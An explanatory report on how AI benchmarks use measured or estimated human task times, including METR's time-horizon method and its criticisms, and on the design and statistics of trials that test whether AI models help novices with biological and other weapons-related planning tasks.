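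## Timed human work in AI benchmarks

Company records show output but rarely the hours spent producing it. Some benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI models, include measured human times. Their makers pay people to do each task without AI, record how long it takes, and then test which tasks an AI model can do. Claims such as "AI can do a day's work" usually come from such comparisons.

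Few benchmarks include human times. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, checked about fifteen well-known benchmarks and found that only one, GAIA, clearly gives the time people need at each level of difficulty. The papers that introduced SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, three of the most widely used benchmarks, give no human times. The best-known times are METR's.

### From timed tasks to a day's work

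METR uses its human times to calculate an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Its original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. A later version has 228 tasks.

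An AI agent attempts each task several times without help, and a program scores the attempts. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the AI succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 50% horizons were four to six times as long as the 80% horizons.

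A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

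Researchers put horizons in familiar terms by comparing them with standard working hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, projects when the trend will reach a working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000). Each figure is the length of a single connected task. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them separately. An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do an employee's day of work, which may consist of twenty short tasks and three meetings. Agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon isn't how long the AI works.

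The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

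The curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that when a researcher altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures on these short tasks had made the curve flatter, which raised the model's estimated success rate on very long tasks.

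### How METR times people

METR pays people, whom it calls baseliners, to do tasks without AI. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average. Most attended universities ranked in the world's top 100. For HCAST, the set that supplied 97 of the original tasks, the baseliners worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

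According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who succeeded at a task also received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people took on that task. The fastest received a further bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

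METR's own staff did the 66 tasks that take under a minute. They used a special web app because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt. For the tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, METR fixed the length at eight hours instead of measuring it. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, and an AI succeeds by matching the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. The people doing RE-Bench tasks could use AI tools, so eight hours may understate how long someone without them would need to reach the same score.

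METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to use a networking command. An employee doing a routine job would need to do less of this, so the recorded times probably overestimate how long such an employee would take.

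### Failed attempts and averages

When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary mean does. METR leaves out failed attempts, partly because estimating how the chance of success grows with time would require many more attempts per task. It also thought many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or interruptions. Its pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

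The choice of rule can change a task's length a lot. In an invented example, five people try to fix a bug. Three succeed, after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and two give up, after 3 and 8 hours.

| Rule | Length of the task |
|---|---|
| Fastest successful attempt | 1 hour |
| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's rule) | 2 hours |
| Ordinary mean of the successes | 2.3 hours |
| Geometric mean of all five, as if the two who gave up had finished | 2.9 hours |
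| All hours worked, divided by the number of successes | 6 hours |

Counting the two failed attempts as finished still underestimates how long the task takes, because those people would have needed more time. An employer would pay for six hours of work, on average, to get one working fix from people like these.

A rule that lengthens every task's estimated time by the same proportion lengthens every time horizon by that proportion too. Using ordinary means would raise METR's averages by about 25%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Leaving them out biases the estimates most on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

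METR also applied its method to the baseliners and got a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although it would pay them for up to eight hours on a task. METR considers this figure artificially low because so many people quit early. An AI with a two-hour horizon is therefore not necessarily better than these professionals.

### Whose time the horizon measures

METR tested three AI models on fixes to its own code, where outside contractors had taken 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. The models succeeded about as often as expected from the contractors' times, and much less often than expected from the maintainers' times. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The models never fully succeeded at it in about 30 attempts.

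Both times are available for only four fixes, but there is good reason to expect this result, because an AI model that sees a project for the first time lacks the maintainers' knowledge of it, as a contractor does. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If the same gap applied to all work, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to jobs that a maintainer finishes in roughly 30 to 95 minutes. The gap is probably smaller for most of METR's tasks, because METR designed them to need little background knowledge.

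### Criticisms of METR's times

Witkin calls METR's baselines "awful" and argues that hourly pay encouraged people to work slowly. That depends on the bonus for speed. Suppose someone earns $75 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, so the fastest person gets an extra $300. Working an extra hour earns another $75, so it raises their expected pay if it lowers their chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points, which could easily be true of someone who doesn't expect to be fastest. But METR's recruits were probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make their times shorter. Nobody has measured the net effect of pay and skill on the times.

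Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores all of them, none involves working with other people, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR acknowledges these differences and tried to measure their effect. It gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a point for each of 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Tasks averaged 3.2 points and none had more than 8, whereas METR thought writing a good research paper would get between 9 and 15. Each point lowered the AI models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. METR replies that models improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. This supports the trend, but only for tasks much less messy than a lot of professional work.

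Tasks that take people the same time can also differ in difficulty for AI, depending on the field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found much shorter horizons for operating a computer by sight, where inaccurate mouse clicks may explain many failures. The horizon doubled about every 3 months in competition maths and every 20 months in Tesla's self-driving software. A claim that AI "can do eight-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task.

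The shortage of long tasks has become a bigger problem as models have improved. The enlarged set has no task over 30 hours, and METR has called measurements above 16 hours unreliable since May 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks with public solutions, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because this removed five RE-Bench tasks on which it had scored high.

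METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any single horizon. In the original study, the horizon doubled about every seven months. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, AI would reach month-long tasks about seven months later. If the true doubling time were twice as long, METR's early projection for that date would have been 4.8 years later.

Witkin replies that the errors may differ between short and long tasks. If specialists needed only two hours for the tasks that took baseliners eight, but still needed eight minutes for the eight-minute tasks, an apparent advance from 8 minutes to 8 hours (5.9 doublings) would really be from 8 minutes to 2 hours (3.9 doublings). A doubling time of 7 months would then become about 10.6 months.

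Errors in estimates of human time have already distorted one measured trend in AI progress. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes, annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. METR had people do four fixes labelled as taking under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two fixes labelled as taking one to four hours took between two and three hours. Because the labels for easy fixes were much too short for newcomers, weaker models' time horizons came out too low and progress looked too fast. Time horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period.

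ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's trend in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, those checks could not show whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR reported.

### Hours in other benchmarks

OpenAI's GDPval uses hours reported by experts, who had 14 years of experience on average, instead of timing people under test conditions. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the average time estimate for each task by the median hourly wage in the occupation to give the task a dollar value. If the experts estimated ten hours for a job that takes five, its dollar value would also be double what it should be.

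When the "faster and cheaper" ratios include review and rework, they put GPT-5's speed advantage at 1.1 to 1.4 times instead of 90. Even these ratios leave out the work of preparing a request, because GDPval gives the model a precise task description and all the files it needs. In a real job, someone has to find out what the client wants and gather the material, and the models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. The benchmark also excludes work that depends on talking to other people, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software.

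METR calculated that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer would be paid for the same task. This comparison includes the model's fees for successful attempts, but not its fees for failed attempts or the time people spend checking which attempts succeeded.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the energy AI uses per dollar of output, has better data for a speed comparison. For each of 220 GDPval tasks, it uses one recorded time for an expert working alone and one for an expert working with AI. The time with AI includes setup, prompting, waiting, review and correction. Dividing the time alone by the time with AI would give a time savings factor for the whole job, if the two results were equally good and the experts equally skilled.

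The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and uses the hours freelancers recorded for them. These hours come from paid work for clients, so they avoid the artificial conditions of a test. But a project done once by one person has only one recorded time. METR found in its own data that 80% of single attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, so a project that took one freelancer ten hours could easily be one that typically takes four hours or twenty-five. The recorded hours may also include time spent learning a client's preferences, which an AI agent doesn't need to spend if the benchmark includes those preferences in its instructions.

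### Tasks too long to time

Timing people becomes very expensive as tasks get longer. If a task takes a month, or 167 hours, and half of all attempts fail after just as long, METR would need six attempts, or about 1,000 hours, to get three successes. At $50 to $100 an hour, that single task would cost $50,000 to $100,000 before bonuses. All the human work in METR's original study came to 2,529 hours, enough for about 15 attempts of this length.

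Benchmark makers estimate many of the longest times instead of recording them. In METR's original set, 21 of 169 tasks (12%) had estimated times. Nguyen and Fithian put the share at 29% in the enlarged set, counting tasks where too few people succeeded. METR bases its estimates on expert opinion, less strictly controlled trial runs and similar tasks that people have completed. MirrorCode, a coding benchmark from Epoch AI, also uses estimates for tasks that would take people weeks.

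METR tested its estimates on tasks that people later completed, and 80% were within a factor of four of the true length, which is only slightly less accurate than timing one person. A task estimated at 160 hours could still plausibly take 40 or 640. The longest tasks in a set are also likely to be overestimated, since some rank among the longest only because their estimates were too high. METR's rough correction for this lowered the time horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

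METR's November 2026 update relies more on estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks with estimated human times far longer than any in the original set. Checking these estimates requires recorded times, which are scarcest for such long tasks. Someone who estimates afternoon-long jobs accurately may be much less accurate about month-long ones, because people then have time to learn new skills, build tools or find a shortcut.

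For some open-ended tasks in the update, METR judged the quality of the work instead. It asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a weakness that a time horizon based on automatically scored tasks would not show, but they can't be converted into hours.

Researchers can also estimate difficulty from AI models' results, as Liu and colleagues do, without consulting people about each task. Their method has to assume that difficulty and time stay related in the same way for work longer than any task with a known human time, but the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that the relationship can change. Asking a language model for the times takes even less effort, but in *WeirdML time horizons*, adjusting such estimates to match the author's own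 guesses made the horizons three to eight times shorter.

### Why a time horizon is not a speedup

A time horizon describes which tasks an AI can do alone. A time savings factor also depends on how long people spend writing instructions, checking the result and redoing failed work. In the examples below, the AI has a horizon of eight hours and β is 1. A person gives it a task, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the AI failed.

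| Task | Time by hand | Instructions and checking | Chance of failure | Average time with AI | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, eight-hour task, easy to check | 8 hours | 1.5 hours | 50% | 5.5 hours | 1.5 |
| Newcomer, eight-hour task, hard to check | 8 hours | 4.5 hours | 50% | 8.5 hours | 0.94 |
| Maintainer who can do the same task in an hour | 1 hour | 45 minutes | 50% | 1.25 hours | 0.8 |
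| Newcomer, one-hour task, easy to check | 1 hour | 25 minutes | 11% | 32 minutes | 1.9 |

The horizon is the same in every row, but the AI nearly doubles one person's speed and slows another down. It helps most on the short task because it rarely fails there. It slows the maintainer down because the task takes eight hours only for someone new to the code.

Doubling the horizon to 16 hours would cut the chance of failure on the eight-hour task from 50% to 33%, but it would not double these factors either. The factor for the newcomer who can easily check the AI's work would rise from 1.5 to 1.9. If the AI never failed, that factor would be 5.3, and only spending less time on instructions or checking could raise it further.

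In METR's data, maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review attempts at fixes in their own code. Three of those fixes had taken a maintainer only five minutes to make. At the average review time, even an AI that always succeeded would make a maintainer at most 1.4 times as fast on such a fix, before counting the time to write the request. Easier fixes were generally quicker to review, so the true limit may be somewhat higher. Another fix had taken a maintainer 235 minutes, and a reliable AI could save nearly four hours on it.

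## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous work

Researchers who study misuse want to know whether AI lets people do things they otherwise could not, such as make a biological weapon. Their baseline is what someone could achieve with existing resources, usually the internet. They mostly measure success rates or scores, because many participants never finish the task without AI and so have no completion time to compare.

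These trials still set time limits, which have ranged from six hours to eight weeks, and someone who would have succeeded a day later counts as a failure. For safety, participants write plans, answer questions or do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. A convincing plan is much easier to produce than a working weapon, so a gain on written tasks may not carry over to practice.

### Early trials

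In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a study in which 15 teams planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had language models from the summer of 2023. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, RAND found no significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans (p = 0.64). If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

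OpenAI's trial the same year compared GPT-4 plus the internet with the internet alone, using 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a 10-point scale, AI raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. The gains were not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of outcomes it had tested. Without such a correction, a trial with many outcomes is likely to produce a few significant results by chance.

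Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. These ratios don't show how good the plans were, because a ratio of 2.53 could mean a rise from 10% to 25% of the available points or from 35% to 89%.

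In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with experience of laboratory biology, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1. The procedure took three days, and everyone could try it twice.

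| Measure | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Final test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

The result in the first row could be due to chance. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were always going to succeed, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. Experts also gave hints to anyone in either group who got stuck, so the control group's results are probably too good a baseline for people working alone.

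### Novices answering questions at a computer

The largest reported gains come from work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of tasks to test 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and each typically did a single coding task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

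Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the 4.16 figure in the same words.

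Participants also recorded their best answer so far at regular intervals. On most sets of tasks, the AI group's scores improved over time, while the control group's barely changed. The control group therefore probably wouldn't have caught up with a few more hours, and the gain can't sensibly be expressed as time saved.

On one virology task, the control group scored 58% and the AI group scored 53%. For this task, Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the published paper describing the method. They suspect this removed much of AI's advantage, because nobody had to search for the information. Whether a trial finds a gain can therefore depend on which resources it treats as already available.

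On three of the four sets of questions with an expert baseline, novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues for help. Those conditions are a reasonable test of what an expert knows, but an expert working on a real problem could spend more time on it.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial, found a much smaller effect. It gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

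The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI having doubled or halved the success rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The forecasters and experts they surveyed were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), considers the measured novice baseline a major result in itself, because experts had disagreed about what novices could do unaided.

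AI may have helped modestly with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. People worked on several tasks at once, so the six days reflect their overall progress more than the time they actively spent growing cells. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in time for the other tasks.

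The researchers also fitted one statistical model to the data from all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

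Small gains can still matter when a project has many steps. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 50% to 60%. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the project rises from 3.1% to 7.8%, a factor of 2.5. In a trial with 76 people in each group, about two would finish without AI and six with it, a difference too small to detect reliably.

The participants' opinions would have been a poor guide to AI's effect. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it helped less. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn a technique better by watching it than by reading about it.

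### Trials of later models

The models in the laboratory trial were old by the time the results appeared. METR notes that developers released four new frontier models during the trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year. METR proposes running a large trial about every six months to check the faster tests that companies run on each new model.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a smaller trial of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had PhD-level training but no experience with biological weapons. They had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, and graders checked it for 18 kinds of critical error, any of which would make the protocol fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than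 a control group of six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the Mythos Preview group's average was well above the 1.8 errors that Anthropic had set in advance as a sign of notable capability.

People with Opus 4.6 also made more errors than those who used its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial (5.6 on average). That probably doesn't mean the newer model was less helpful, because each group had only ten people and the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

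In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe, and outside experts judged how much the model had helped and whether the plans would work. No plan scored highly on both. The trial had no control group, so the experts had to imagine what the same biologists would have written without the model, which is as difficult as imagining how long one's own work would have taken without AI.

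Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts test the model. The typical expert thought it saved meaningful time, and experts said it could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session, though nobody timed the reading. Several felt the model helped most in areas they knew least about, but one warned that people may just not notice errors outside their own field.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but did not think it had reached the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In a review of Anthropic's decision on the next version, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urges the company to expand its tests with human participants and work with outside groups on new ones.

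### Ratios and low control scores

A ratio can make the same gain look very large or very small, depending on how well the control group did.

| Comparison | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, hard task | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4 |
| Invented example, easier task | 40% | 46% | 6 points | 1.15 |
| Zhang and colleagues, virology questions | 5% | 28% | 23 points | 5.4 |
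| Zhang and colleagues, questions on human pathogens | 10% | 41% | 31 points | 4.0 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55% | 69% | 14 points | 1.25 |

On each of the invented tasks, AI would add 60 successes per 1,000 people, but the ratios are 4 and 1.15. In the real results, AI raised scores by more points on the pathogen questions than on the virology questions, but by a smaller ratio. The ratio is useful for judging how much AI multiplies an existing threat, and the difference for estimating how many more people could succeed. Readers can calculate both if a study reports the scores with and without AI.

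Ratios are also unstable when few people in the control group succeed. In a control group of 50, a 2% success rate is one person. If one more had succeeded, the ratio in the first example would have fallen from 4 to 2.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proposes the ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift, because it allows comparisons between studies that use different scores. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which the paper would treat as a warning that AI has given people a new ability. But everyone in a small control group can fail by chance. If 5% of people could do a task without AI, a control group of ten would have no successes about 60% of the time.

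High control scores cause the opposite problem. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials to detect a ratio of 5 or more, but if the control group scores above 20%, even a perfect score with AI gives a ratio below 5. The ratio also depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. Compared with Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview cut critical errors by 35% but raised the number of checks passed by only 20%, from 11.4 to 13.7 out of 18.

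Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that few or no people can complete without AI, since a trial can't find a gain if most of the control group already succeeds. That makes sense, but such tasks also produce low control-group scores, which make ratios unreliable. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows that a task may also be too hard for both groups.

### What the control group can use

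Keeping AI away from a control group is difficult now that search engines include it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, gives preliminary advice for uplift trials. It recommends that researchers monitor whether participants follow the rules, for example by giving them devices with controls installed, and report any serious breaches.

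Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use the version of Google search without AI summaries. Their platform recorded every use of its own AI models, but they could not rule out that people used AI elsewhere. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, email and messaging on the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI to study. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

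If people in the control group secretly use AI, the measured gain can shrink. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5% to 17%, but a quarter of the control group uses it. The control group's success rate is then 8%, so the measured difference falls from 12 points to 9, and the ratio falls from 3.4 to 2.1.

Whether the control group can use AI also affects what a trial measures. Anthropic compares its models with the tools available in 2023, when AI was much weaker. Meta's safety framework counts existing AI among the resources people already have. A new model could be much more helpful than the tools of 2023 but add little to what people can do with models they can already download. Comparing a new model with existing AI is useful for deciding whether its release adds to the danger, but it can miss a gradual increase. If each of five successive models makes success 1.2 times as likely,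 each increase may seem small, but together they make success about 2.5 times as likely.

Participants also need a reason to try hard. McCaslin and colleagues suggest fair hourly pay plus bonuses for reaching milestones, because real attackers may be very motivated and persistent. But bonuses also give people a reason to cheat. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus, so they had little reason to use AI secretly, but perhaps also little reason to persist with a frustrating search. If people without AI give up sooner than a determined attacker would, baseline performance is too low and the gain from AI looks too large.

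The word "novice" covers very different people. In the laboratory trial, 81% were undergraduates and half were studying biology-related subjects, though most had very little practical experience. Some participants in the computer-based study had experience testing language models. McCaslin and colleagues warn that employees of AI companies may be more technically skilled than many attackers and may help one another. They ask researchers to describe how they recruited participants and what education and AI experience the participants had.

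It is unclear which users AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot mistakes. OpenAI's 2024 results weakly support this. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed AI's effect on the cell-growing task, but nobody in their trial had much experience.

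The results also depend on how well participants use AI. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have used photographs to help diagnose problems. McCaslin and colleagues note that training only the AI group could also teach that group some biology, which would inflate the measured gain. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone the same four-hour course on AI before assigning the groups.

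### Adding a test of AI alone

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every trial compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The uplift ratio divides the score of people with AI by the score of people alone. Their synergy ratio divides that same score by the score of people alone or of AI alone, whichever is higher. A synergy ratio below 1 means that people with AI scored lower than the better of the two did alone.

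Zhang and colleagues' results show why it is useful to compare novices using AI with AI alone. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 25% and AI alone scored 49%, a synergy ratio of about 0.5. The novices would have done better by copying the AI's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone.

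When a model working alone does better than people using it, the trial probably understates what a more skilled or more trusting user could achieve with that model. In Anthropic's protocol trial, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical errors over five attempts alone, slightly fewer than the 4.3 averaged by biologists using it. Researchers can't easily make this comparison for laboratory work, because somebody has to handle the equipment.

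### Testing against a threshold

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how large a gain would be serious, preferably before it sees the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* proposes a rule for deciding this and applies it in a trial by Amazon, in which 527 participants with limited scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in invented scenarios. On the first day, one group had six hours to write a plan with an unreleased AI model, while two groups used only the internet. One of these two groups returned for four more hours to revise its plans with AI. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which involved AI.

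AI's help counted as material uplift only if it improved at least one score by 10% of its range, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Both improvements also had to be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Only the radiological plans met the standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the threshold when retested.

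The experts judged that 19% to 69% of the AI-assisted plans, depending on the field, contained expert-level instruction. This was enough to pass a separate test in all four fields. An AI can therefore give expert-level instruction without adding much to what people can do with a search engine, and a test with no control group would not show this.

The people who revised their plans with AI also had four more hours to work on them, and no group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. Requiring a gain on new plans as well guards against a false alarm, but the rule could then miss a model that helps people only to start a plan or only to improve one.

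Time limits can also distort the scores, because AI writes quickly and a plan may look more complete just because it is longer. In its instructions, Amazon reminded the experts that a real attacker might have weeks or months, and told them not to mark down brief notes that covered the necessary steps if the writer could probably have added the detail with more time.

Measuring the gain in percentage points avoids the problem with ratios, but it can miss large relative increases when success is rare. If the chance that an attack succeeds rose from 2% to 8%, the gain would fall short of the 10-point threshold, even though four times as many attacks would succeed.

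Amazon also compared the plans with historical attacks. In a database of 42 radiological plots, three, or about 7%, led to the use of a weapon. The experts gave the AI-assisted radiological plans an average chance of at least 23%. Experts judging a plan on paper can't see many of the things that stop a real attack, so the higher figure doesn't show that AI made the plans more dangerous than real plots.

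Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous gain is worse than raising a false alarm, so trials should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest gain that would matter. They also want researchers to report results both with and without corrections for multiple tests. To claim that a model is safe, researchers would have to show that its effect lies within limits they chose in advance. By that standard, the main result of Hong and colleagues is evidence against a fivefold increase in success, but not against a twofold one.

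### The case for description

After their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal significance tests do not make sense for uplift trials, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They recommend dividing the work into stages, having everyone attempt each stage even if they failed the previous one, and recording the number and type of mistakes at each. Observers would also describe how people use the AI.

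The researchers observed problems that a success rate doesn't capture. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text version used later did not have this problem, but some users said its long answers slowed them down. Such details suggest how a model might fail to help and where a developer could add safeguards.

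Describing what participants do can't replace a control group, though, because observers who see ten people make few mistakes with AI still need to know how many mistakes similar people make without it. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that larger studies are more informative. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial and also studied the participants' conversations with AI. They found that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks, which helps explain why asking for materials sooner did not lead people to ask for the right ones.

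### Expert-estimated hours for cyber tasks

Cyber tasks more often have a baseline in hours because an AI can attempt them alone on a computer. Some tasks have recorded times from professionals, as in METR's benchmark, and experts can estimate the rest. If experts estimate that a simulated break-in would take a person 20 hours and an AI succeeds at it, the AI gets credit for a 20-hour task.

Like any time horizon, this does not measure how much time AI would save a particular person. For a novice who would never have succeeded alone, the gain is the change in the chance of success, not the 20 hours.

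The estimate also depends on whom the experts imagine doing the task. An outside attacker usually starts without a maintainer's knowledge of the system, so a newcomer's time is the better baseline. Experts who helped build the exercise could easily underestimate how long a newcomer would take.

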